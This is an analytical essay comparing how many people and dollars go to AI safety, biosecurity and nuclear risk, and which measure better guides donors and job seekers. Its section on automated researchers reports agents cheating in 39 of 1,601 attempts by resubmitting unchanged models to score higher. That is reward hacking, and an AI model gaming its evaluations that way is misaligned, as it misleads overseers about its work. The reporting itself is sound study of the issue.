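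Dividing each organisation's pay by its own average salary would return the headcounts of 40 and 55, which treats the difference in pay as a difference in price. Dividing by a common wage instead assumes that people do research in proportion to their pay. Anthropic's team does more research than NTI's if its average member gets more than about 1.4 times (55/40) as much done. Its average pay is 2.5 times as high, so only part of the difference in pay would have to reflect ability.

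### Does higher pay reflect scarcer skill?

The case for counting a highly paid researcher as more than one person is that employers would not keep paying so much unless they got more in return. A few people may be able to design an experiment that would take others years, but a headcount counts them the same as anyone else. METR will consider paying well above its stated range for exceptional researchers. If such people are concentrated in AI safety, headcounts understate the effort there and make the field look more neglected than it is, compared with biosecurity and nuclear policy.

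This argument is strongest when the people being compared could take the same jobs. If Anthropic and METR are competing for two machine-learning researchers and both offer one twice as much as the other, the higher offers are reasonable evidence that they expect more from that person. The evidence isn't conclusive, because employers can misjudge people and may pay well-known researchers partly for the publicity they bring.

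Pay is much weaker evidence for comparisons between fields. Safety researchers at AI companies have skills that those companies also need for commercial products, so their salaries partly reflect what they could earn by making AI more capable. A nuclear specialist who understands Chinese weapons policy may be just as hard to replace, but has few potential employers, many of which depend on donations. NTI pays a mid-career specialist less than Google DeepMind pays an engineer with three years' experience, although the NTI job requires at least twice as much experience.

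A salary also doesn't reflect the benefit to the public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped persuade the US government to review its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but it couldn't charge anyone for the reduction in risk. Some safety research at AI companies also makes their products more reliable, and customers pay for that. Part of the gap in pay therefore comes from who benefits from the work and whether they can pay for it.

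Weighting researchers by pay therefore makes most sense within technical AI safety, where they can move between employers. Using the same weights across all three fields would count much of the AI industry's commercial demand for researchers as extra work on reducing risk.

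## Do dollars and headcounts rank the three risks differently?

If we count only people and money aimed at catastrophic risk and leave out governments' biosecurity budgets, AI safety is larger than biosecurity by both measures, with about seven times as many people and several times as much money. Biosecurity and nuclear risk reduction are harder to rank because philanthropists give them similar amounts, nobody seems to have published a headcount for nuclear risk, and which field looks larger can depend on how broadly each is defined.

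The dollar totals are patchier than the headcounts. Many are several years old, and most leave out either companies or governments.

### AI safety

Money for AI safety comes from philanthropy, governments and the AI companies, and no published total seems to include all three. The older figures are small. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, and a 2020 estimate by 80,000 Hours put yearly spending in the tens of millions of dollars.

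Single funders now give more than that. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. For 2026, Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. If Longview only matches its 2025 figure, the three will together give $180 million to $200 million.

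Some of that money may go to other causes, and the sum could count a gift twice if it passes through two funders. But it leaves out most other donors, including one that reportedly gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and doesn't publish all its AI safety grants. Longview may also give far more than it did last year. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of last year to $266 million in June, and doubling that increase gives about $354 million for a full year. Half a year is a weak basis for a forecast, though, because grants are unevenly spread over time.

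None of these sums includes what the companies spend on their own safety staff. Multiplying headcounts by costs per FTE gives a rough total that does. McAleese's tables list 988 FTEs outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For these, the low estimate uses $200,000 each a year, a guess meant to reflect universities and small non-profits, and the high estimate uses NTI's $382,000. For staff at those three companies, both estimates use the $638,000 calculated earlier for an Anthropic researcher.

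| | Outside the companies | Inside the companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 988 × $200,000 = $198 million | 105 × $638,000 = $67 million | $265 million |
| High | 988 × $382,000 = $377 million | 373 × $638,000 = $238 million | $615 million |

The companies account for a quarter of the low total and almost two fifths of the high one, mostly because the high estimate uses Glass.ai's wider count of safety staff. Computing would add another $26 million to $93 million, at $250,000 for each company researcher.

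This estimate can't show whether dollars and headcounts rank the three risks the same way, because it is itself based on headcounts. The grants are better evidence, since they come from a separate source.

### Biosecurity

Foundations spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, loosely defined, according to a rough estimate from early 2024. The estimate ranges from $780 million to $1.6 billion, based on low and high guesses for each foundation that a search found to be funding work on disease outbreaks. Most of the money comes from the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and most of it pays for vaccines, disease surveillance, treatments and research into how pathogens cause disease.

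Only about $38 million of this, or 4%, goes to priorities specific to global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR). The author got this figure by assuming that each foundation divides its money equally among the areas it lists. Adding up the giving of the four funders that focus on catastrophic risk produces a similar answer:

$30 million + $10 million + $1.7 million + $1 million = $42.7 million.

Both results are based on the same four funders, so they don't confirm each other. But a narrow philanthropic total of about $40 million is reasonable for the early 2020s. It has hardly changed since 2019, when 80,000 Hours estimated biosecurity funding within effective altruism at $41 million. Funders connected to that movement probably supply over 80% of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks, so the two figures cover much the same donors.

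Government spending is far larger and much harder to measure. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2020 that all biosecurity spending was in the billions, including about $3 billion that the US government had planned for 2019. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, estimated US spending at $24.3 billion in 2023. The pandemic came between those dates, so some of the eightfold difference is probably real growth, but the later figure also covers many departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense.

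80,000 Hours reduced its total to about $1 billion because little of the spending addresses the worst risks. Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2% of government health security money is relevant, which would imply a much larger reduction. That percentage would leave less than $60 million if applied to the $3 billion alone, or less than $486 million if applied to the $24.3 billion. The choice of base and weight therefore affects the total more than any uncertainty about the foundations does.

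### A five-year request read as one year's budget

The 2024 estimate also mistook a request for five years of funding for the annual US biosecurity budget, which shows how easily a dollar total can go wrong. The Biden administration had requested $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness, to be available over that period. Compared with a guess of $100 billion for all the world's governments, this figure made the United States responsible for about 90% of public spending.

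A reader pointed out the error. Spread evenly over five years, $88.2 billion is $17.6 billion a year. The $88.2 billion was also only a request, and Congress may approve less. The author switched to the Council on Strategic Risks' figure of $24.3 billion, which lowers the American share to 24%.

The mistake also affected the estimated world total. The author had reached $100 billion by assuming that governments spend about 1% of their health budgets on biosecurity, a percentage based on British figures and the misread American one. After the correction, the author treated $100 billion as an upper limit and thought the true total might be half as much. The corrected American share would be about a quarter if the total is $100 billion and 49% if it is $50 billion.

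The error also affected the advice. The author had concluded that US policy was the clearest way to move large sums into biosecurity, but removed that conclusion while still suspecting it was true. Two points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale represent a factor of ten. Reading a five-year sum as one year's spending therefore makes a field look about 1.4 points less neglected than it is, which could decide a close comparison between two risks.

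### Nuclear risk

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020. The figure comes from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations, and appears in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). The MacArthur Foundation gave about $15 million of that annual total, and announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

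Estimates of what remained differ by about $10 million. Toma expected the total to settle at about $42 million, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023) subtracts MacArthur's money without adding Longview's and arrives at about $30 million. By then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had also funded nuclear grants, had collapsed. Benjamin Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) also gives perhaps $30 million, though it may rely on the same data.

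No total for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The largest recent announcement is of a consortium led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, with $10.2 million for an initial two years. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) describes it as a possible way to reverse the decline. At $5.1 million a year, it would replace about a third of what MacArthur gave. Some of that money isn't new, since two of the consortium's partners, Founders Pledge and Longview, already made nuclear grants.

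Foundation grants also understate what the non-profits spend. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a review from about 2015 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that several major US foundations gave around $30 million a year. It listed NTI separately, with a budget of $17 million to $18 million that came mainly from other sources. NTI now spends about $21 million a year, partly on biosecurity, so including it could raise a $30 million total by more than half. The 2015 and 2023 figures are similar, but the earlier one covered fewer donors, so they don't show that funding returned to its old level.

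A wide count of nuclear spending includes the $63.4 billion a year that the US government alone spends on nuclear weapons, according to Toma. Most of that goes to maintaining and operating the arsenal. 80,000 Hours has guessed that between $1 billion and $10 billion a year goes to reducing the risk of nuclear war, which implies that most weapons spending does little or nothing to reduce that risk.

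### Money and people within effective altruism

The 2019 figures for effective altruism, which Benjamin Todd compiled for 80,000 Hours, are the only ones that give both dollars and headcounts for several of these risks. They have no separate row for nuclear war, which would fall under the category of other catastrophic risks, along with extreme climate change.

| Cause | Money | Share of money | People | Share of people | Money per person |
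|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 44% | 133 | 6% | $1,390,000 |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% | 96 | 4% | $427,000 |
| AI risk | $40 million | 10% | 430 | 18% | $93,000 |
| Other catastrophic risks | $11 million | 3% | 239 | 10% | $46,000 |

Of the table's three rows on catastrophic risk, biosecurity has the most money, slightly more than AI, but the fewest people. AI has more money and more people than other catastrophic risks. Going by this table, the most neglected area would be other catastrophic risks to a donor, but biosecurity to someone choosing a career.

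Combining money and people doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on what a year of work is worth. Biosecurity and other catastrophic risks have equal totals when

41 + 96v = 11 + 239v,

where v is the value of one person's year in millions of dollars. The solution is v = 0.21, or $210,000. At Todd's assumed value of $100,000, biosecurity is the larger of the two, with $51 million against $35 million. One commenter thought $400,000 was closer to the truth, and at that value other catastrophic risks are larger, with $107 million against $79 million.

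The gap is widest for global health. Another commenter suggested that this is because a huge workforce outside effective altruism already does the work the movement wants done, so one more committed person is easily replaced and adds little. A donor, however, can pay existing organisations to do more. Todd agreed that this was part of the reason, but considered it only a moderate reason to give to global health over biosecurity. He added that GiveWell, which recommends health charities, attracts many donors who wouldn't fund other causes.

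Biosecurity shows a milder version of the same pattern, although the commenter thought the explanation didn't apply there because most biosecurity specialists have different priorities from effective altruists. The reason may be that the survey behind the headcounts missed many people paid by the grants. A commenter familiar with animal welfare groups guessed that under 10% of staff at many of the larger ones engaged with the rest of effective altruism, and that far fewer answered the survey. The same could be true of a health security centre that receives a large grant. The ranking by headcount is therefore sound for the movement's own members, but it is a poor guide to the workforce that the grants support.

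The near tie in money has also disappeared since 2019. Three funders alone plan to give several times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the whole movement gave it then, while narrow biosecurity philanthropy was still around $40 million a few years after 2019.

### The two measures side by side

Blank cells in the table mark totals that nobody seems to have published.

| Field | Scope | People | Dollars a year |
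|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Narrow | 1,100 FTEs to a few thousand people | $265–615 million (2025–26, calculated from headcounts) |
| Biosecurity | Narrow | Under 100 to 160 | About $40 million (philanthropy, early 2020s) |
| Nuclear risk | Narrow | | $30–42 million (philanthropy without MacArthur) |
| AI safety | Wide | | |
| Biosecurity | Wide | | $50–100 billion (governments), about $1 billion (foundations) |
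| Nuclear risk | Wide | | At least $63.4 billion (US government) |

None of the three fields has a headcount at wide scope, so a full comparison is possible only for AI safety and biosecurity at narrow scope.

| Pair | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and biosecurity | Order holds: AI safety is larger by both measures | Cannot be determined |
| AI safety and nuclear risk | AI safety is larger by money and probably by people | Cannot be determined |
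| Biosecurity and nuclear risk | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined by people; the order by money depends on whose money counts |

Differences in cost per FTE are far too small to reverse the narrow ranking of AI safety and biosecurity. AI safety has 1,100 people and biosecurity has 160, so biosecurity would have to spend almost seven times as much per person to match AI safety's total. Even at the low assumption of $200,000 for an AI safety worker outside the companies, that would be nearly $1.4 million per biosecurity specialist. Biosecurity's $40 million divided by 160 people is $250,000 each. The spending and headcount figures are a few years apart, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

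Defining biosecurity more broadly could reverse the ranking by money. If 2% of US biosecurity spending is relevant to catastrophes, including it adds as much as $486 million to the field, which puts biosecurity within the range calculated for AI safety. With 80,000 Hours' adjusted figure of $1 billion, biosecurity would be clearly larger than AI safety. Biosecurity's headcount might rise too, but nobody has counted the public health staff involved or estimated how much of their time is relevant.

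The narrow comparison between AI safety and nuclear risk lacks a nuclear headcount, but non-profit budgets limit how high it could be. Toma's $42 million plus all of NTI's $21 million would pay about 970 people at $65,000 each, the midpoint salary for the junior post at the Federation of American Scientists. That is fewer than McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, and the actual number must be much lower because non-profits also pay for offices, travel and experienced staff. The limit doesn't apply to people employed by governments and international organisations, such as treaty negotiators and nuclear inspectors. Their stated purpose could qualify them for a narrow count, and including them might put nuclear risk ahead.

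Cost per FTE matters most when comparing biosecurity with nuclear risk, where funding is nearly equal. At NTI's $382,000 per person, $30 million to $42 million would pay for 79 to 110 nuclear specialists, fewer than the 160 in biosecurity. At $200,000 per person, it would pay for 150 to 210. A modest difference in overheads would therefore be enough for dollars and headcounts to rank the two fields differently.

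Scope affects the ranking of biosecurity and nuclear risk much more when they are ranked by money. Foundations give over 20 times as much to loosely defined biosecurity as they gave to nuclear issues before MacArthur left, while the US government spends about 2.6 times as much on nuclear weapons as on biosecurity. Nuclear risk therefore looks far more neglected than biosecurity in philanthropy, but less neglected in US public spending. Vaccine research explains much of the first gap and the upkeep of the arsenal explains most of the second, so neither ratio is a good guide to how much effort goes into preventing catastrophes.

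### Did nuclear staff leave when MacArthur's money did?

MacArthur's departure removed about 32% of the field's philanthropic money, so it should be a good test of whether headcount falls when funding does. At $200,000 to $382,000 per FTE, $15 million a year pays for 39 to 75 people. If no other donor replaced the money, the field should eventually have lost about that many jobs.

The money ran out gradually. MacArthur had been giving an average of $15 million a year, and it made $30 million in final grants, which Toma expected to run at about $10 million a year until 2023. Organisations can spend a grant long after they receive it, and in May 2025 Persbo and Seyle still expected the final grants to keep some organisations "on life support through the next year or so". Job losses caused by the end of this funding could therefore have come as late as 2026.

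Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" and claimed very high confidence. But the same report's key uncertainties include whether experts will move to other fields and which organisations will close or shrink. The report was an appeal to new funders, and it is good evidence about which organisations were vulnerable to losing MacArthur's funding, since some grantees had few other major funders. It was written before the last grants had gone out and contains no staff count, so it can't show what happened to their employees.

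There is little evidence from after the withdrawal, and it is mixed. NTI's spending on pay rose by about 4% in 2024, the year after the final grants were due, so at least one large employer shows no sign of a sudden cut. But NTI is a poor test because it has depended less on foundations than many of its peers. Persbo and Seyle describe a shortage of new people entering the field, but they treat it as one cause of the funding crisis. A field that attracts few newcomers and few fresh ideas gives donors less reason to stay.

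People and money had been leaving the field long before MacArthur's announcement in 2021. In 2019, N Square's interviewees were already describing departures. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to figures that Persbo and Seyle quote from a former MacArthur vice president. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the following decade. If staff numbers fell after 2021, it would therefore be hard to attribute the fall to MacArthur without knowing how fast people were already leaving.

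It is therefore unknown whether staff numbers fell with the money or later, though the long tail of the final grants makes a delay more likely. During a delay, the nuclear risk field would shrink in dollars but not in headcount. For example, if $47 million had paid for 123 people at $382,000 each, and $15 million then disappeared before anyone left, total spending would fall by about a third, to $260,000 per person, while the headcount stayed at 123.

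If the field is defined broadly, the loss would be too small to notice in either measure. The $15 million is about 0.02% of what the US government spends on nuclear weapons each year, and no more than 1.5% of 80,000 Hours' lowest guess for work on reducing nuclear risk.

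## Which measure better shows what one more researcher or dollar would add?

If a field loses a third of its money before anyone leaves, its researchers are still there, but they have less to spend on travel, computing and laboratories. What one more person or dollar would then add depends on how people and other inputs combine. Economists often describe this with a production function:

Y = A × H^a × K^b.

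Y is research output, H is the number of FTEs, K is yearly spending on everything except pay, and A is the field's general productivity. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each input. For example, 1% more researchers produce about 0.6% more output if a is 0.6.

With K fixed, one more researcher adds the slope of Y with respect to H:

∂Y/∂H = a × A × H^(a−1) × K^b = aY/H.

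By the same reasoning, one more dollar of other spending adds bY/K. Someone choosing a career therefore needs to know H, while a donor buying equipment needs to know K. The dollar total usually published for a field combines pay and other spending, so it is neither H nor K.

Y appears in both formulas, so the amount of each input affects the value of adding more of the other. If b is 0.3, doubling K makes an extra researcher 23% more productive, which a headcount wouldn't show. But if the benefit to the world follows the logarithmic rule, growing with ln(Y), then Y cancels out and an extra researcher is worth a constant times a/H. In that case headcount is a sound guide for career choice, provided that the constant and a are similar in the fields being compared.

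### An example with fellowships

The non-profit MATS runs research fellowships in AI safety. In autumn 2026 it gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. In a hypothetical programme with 100 fellows on those terms, leaving out housing, meals and travel, K is the combined computing budget of $800,000 a month. If this programme produces 1,000 units of research a month, additions to it would produce the amounts in the table under two invented pairs of exponents.

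| Addition | People matter more (a = 0.6, b = 0.3) | Computing matters more (a = 0.3, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One more fellow | 6 units | 3 units |
| $1,000 spent on stipends | 1.2 units | 0.6 units |
| $1,000 spent on computing | 0.375 units | 0.75 units |

A donor should pay for fellows in the first case and for computing in the second. The headcount and the budget are the same in both, so the donor couldn't tell from either figure which case applies.

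The gain also depends on who pays for the new fellow. If the stipend comes out of the computing budget, the programme in the first case gains 6 units and loses 1.875 (5 × 0.375), a net gain of about 4.1. In the second case it gains 3 units and loses 3.75, so hiring the fellow reduces output. A person who joins a field with a tight budget can therefore add much less than one would expect from the headcount, unless they bring their own funding or do better work than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

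### Juniors, supervisors and grantmakers in AI safety

The production function and a headcount both treat researchers as interchangeable. Evidence on hiring in AI safety suggests that this is badly wrong. A spring 2026 review of the field's talent needs forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships that year, about twice the 1,100 FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for the whole field. If the field grew by 26% a year, the upper estimate of growth on its technical side, it would create about 290 posts, or one for every seven to nine fellowship graduates, and people leaving would open up some more.

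Many of these graduates are at the start of their careers and need supervision. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can mentor juniors limits how much organisations can do. Employers respond by hiring only the few juniors who can already work without much help. The spring review relies partly on these interviews, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. The interviews also show what employers believe is holding them back, but don't measure what an extra supervisor would add.

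If the employers are right, a field could have, for example, 20 senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and 100 juniors who want to work. Eighty juniors would find a supervisor and 20 wouldn't. One more junior would add nothing, but one more senior researcher would add their own work and that of four juniors. Either recruit would raise the headcount from 120 to 121.

The review also reports a shortage outside research, of heads of operations, and an organisation without one may be unable to take on more researchers. It found almost no current public information about what employers need for policy work. Its author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, so the review is better evidence of where the shortages are than of how large they are.

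Grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation should fund, are a much smaller group. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 FTEs worldwide, or 70 to 90 with programme leaders and advisers. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. One more grantmaker would increase the AI safety headcount by about 0.1% but the number of grantmakers by 2% to 3%. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw the organisation reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because it lacked the staff to assess them.

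lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The organisation expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from its main funder in 2026. That would exceed the $265 million to $615 million calculated earlier for the whole field, although some grants may cover several years of work. If the forecast is right, money for AI safety is now much less scarce than the headcount-based estimate implied.

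The $30 million overstates what the new grantmaker adds. According to lukeprog, the money would usually sit unspent for another year if nobody filled the post, so the hire mainly gets it spent sooner. If a year's delay makes a grant 10% less useful, the benefit of hiring is equivalent to $3 million. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon would estimate a much larger loss from delay.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether grantmakers are in short supply. One extrapolated McAleese's count to 1,400 FTEs and divided by 50 grantmakers to get 28 people per grantmaker. If organisations average about ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations each, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker preferred to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded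 them. Finding a founder and helping them start an organisation also takes far longer than judging an application. The first reader answered that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects.

That answer is partly convincing, because fixing a shortage of projects takes different recruits from fixing a shortage of people to assess them. Hazell's account of delayed proposals is evidence of the second shortage, but it comes from one funder. Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they still had room for it. lukeprog replied in general terms that some groups are waiting for Coefficient Giving to find time to reassess them, while others would spend the extra money on work that falls below its standard. A donor can give directly to a group of the first kind without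 waiting for the reassessment. An extra dollar could then add a good deal there and almost nothing in Coefficient Giving's account, even though both dollars count equally towards the field's total.

### Government money and independent advice on nuclear policy

For nuclear risk, the problem is deciding whose dollars to count. In an online exchange, one person estimated that about $4 billion a year goes to reducing nuclear risk, mostly from governments, and argued that a problem with plenty of funding from any source should be less pressing than one with little. Another replied that civil society spends almost nothing on nuclear risk, so a donor's money would achieve a lot.

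The choice of denominator changes the result by about four points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. Another $1 million is 0.025% of $4 billion, but 2.1% of the $47 million that private donors gave before MacArthur left and 3.3% of the $30 million that Founders Pledge thought remained.

The $4 billion figure rests on a guess by 80,000 Hours, which the second person called entirely made up. The first defended it as plausible because it is only about 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022. Changing the government total wouldn't settle their argument, which was mainly about whether philanthropic and government money serve the same purpose.

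If government and philanthropic spending are substitutes, progress depends on their sum. With diminishing returns, the billions governments already spend make a donor's next dollar worth little. One argument for expecting this by default is that governments would otherwise fund the philanthropic projects themselves. If some obvious projects remain undone, there may be reasons that outsiders don't see.

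If the two are complements, progress is better described by something like A × G^g × P^p, where g and p are again exponents. An extra philanthropic dollar then adds p times total progress divided by P, an amount that grows as G grows. The second person had this kind of relationship in mind. On this view, many of the best uses of philanthropic money are to challenge, advise or lobby the government, which governments can't pay for themselves. Larger weapons budgets would give independent critics more to influence.

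The first argument holds only if governments want to reduce nuclear risk, recognise good opportunities and are free to pay for them. This is a reasonable assumption for guarding nuclear material or detecting attacks, which governments have their own reasons to do, but much less so for criticism of a government's own weapons plans. A ministry can commission outside advice, but it has little reason to fund a campaign against its own programme, and an institute that depends on the ministry's money has a reason to soften its conclusions.

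The second argument holds only if independent advice changes decisions and a lack of money is what limits it. NTI's part in persuading the US government to review its safeguards against accidental use shows that outsiders can have influence. But one success doesn't show how much influence another million dollars would buy, especially if officials ignore most of the advice they already receive.

The first person also objected that, even if the second argument is right, anyone who counts only philanthropic money should count only the part of the problem that philanthropy can address. If returns are logarithmic, spending is measured in millions of dollars and the whole problem is set at 1, an extra dollar is worth 1/4,000 by the first method and s/47 by the second, where s is the share of the problem that independent work can address. The two values are equal when s = 47/4,000, or about 1.2%.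 With $30 million instead of $47 million, they are equal when s is about 0.75%.

So if independent work can address even about 1% of the problem, the government-inclusive total understates the value of donating to it. It seems likely that it can, since decisions about which weapons to build and when to use them are a large part of the risk. The philanthropic total is the better guide for a donor funding independent analysis, and the government-inclusive total is better for one funding work that governments already buy. The first person also preferred to estimate the cost-effectiveness of particular projects once the choice becomes this narrow. That avoids choosing a total, but it requires evidence about influence that neither person offered.

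### Are automated researchers people or equipment?

AI systems that do research make H and K harder to tell apart. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested such systems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller AI models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

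For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one advanced chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. One other safety test stayed hidden from them.

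The top-scoring methods outperformed the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the top-scoring methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests the agents could see.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In another experiment, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

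Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck in noisy scoring. The size of the agents' lead depends on whether averages or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic describes the agents' best method as only 20% better than the best human proposal.

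The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not including the chips used for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Counting agents by their working hours would make headcounts meaningless. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours, or about 139 FTEs at 1,800 hours a year. A donation of that size could seem to enlarge McAleese's field by an eighth without adding anyone who can decide what to study. It is better to count the agents' running costs as part of K and the people who direct them as part of H. This fits the division of labour that Chen and colleagues recommend, in which humans choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

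As AI agents take over more of the work, output depends less on the number of researchers and more on spending, so headcount becomes a worse guide to how much research a field can do. In the fellowship example, moving from the first pair of exponents to the second halves what another fellow adds and doubles what another $1,000 of computing adds.

How far this goes depends on how much safety research has a reliable test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the same study, limits the claim in its title to failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such test and are hard for people to check. Automated research in those areas could look convincing while containing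 serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to cause harm. Extra agents could then make people wrongly confident that a system is safe.

People who can check the work would become more valuable in that case. Some checking is necessary even where good tests exist, since Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. The MATS interviews suggest that automation also raises the standard human researchers must meet to be hired. Automation may therefore worsen the shortage of senior researchers while reducing the need for juniors.

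### How many people would be enough?

In a comment on *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), a reader named Sanjay asked Benjamin Hilton whether 80,000 Hours would like the 400 people to become 500 or 500,000. He asked because a slightly understaffed field and a severely understaffed one call for different responses.

If returns are logarithmic, the next person always adds something. A field has enough people when the next one would do as much good somewhere else. Suppose returns are logarithmic in both AI safety and biosecurity, but the same percentage increase in people does ten times as much good in AI safety. With 160 people in biosecurity, the next person would do equal good in either field when AI safety has 1,600. If the increase does only five times as much good, that number falls to 800, which is below McAleese's count. Which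 field would gain more from the next person therefore depends at least as much on judgements about risk and tractability as on the headcounts.

McAleese replied to Sanjay in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs would be the minimum, based on his comparison with large technical projects. Besides the Human Genome Project and ITER, his examples were the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000 researchers and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics, and the particle physics laboratory CERN, with about 3,000 researchers on site. He acknowledged that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of examples, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and discovering the law of gravitation took one. His main examples all succeeded or are still running, so they can't show how often a few thousand people fail to solve a problem.

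Hilton had doubts about refining his count, partly because more work couldn't easily remove the gaps in the data or the need to judge whom to include. He was right about the decision he had in mind, which was whether AI safety was small enough to deserve more people.

The count matters more to anyone who accepts McAleese's minimum. The field would have to grow two- or threefold from his own figure of 1,100 to reach that minimum, but it may already have reached it by 80,000 Hours' looser estimate of a few thousand people working on major AI risks. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from their different definitions, so a more careful count would help only if it also identified who is doing the kind of work McAleese meant.

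Another reader asked Hilton to add a similar estimate for at least one other cause, so that people could interpret the AI figure. A rough nuclear headcount made using the same rules would help someone choosing between AI safety and nuclear policy more than another revision of the AI count would.
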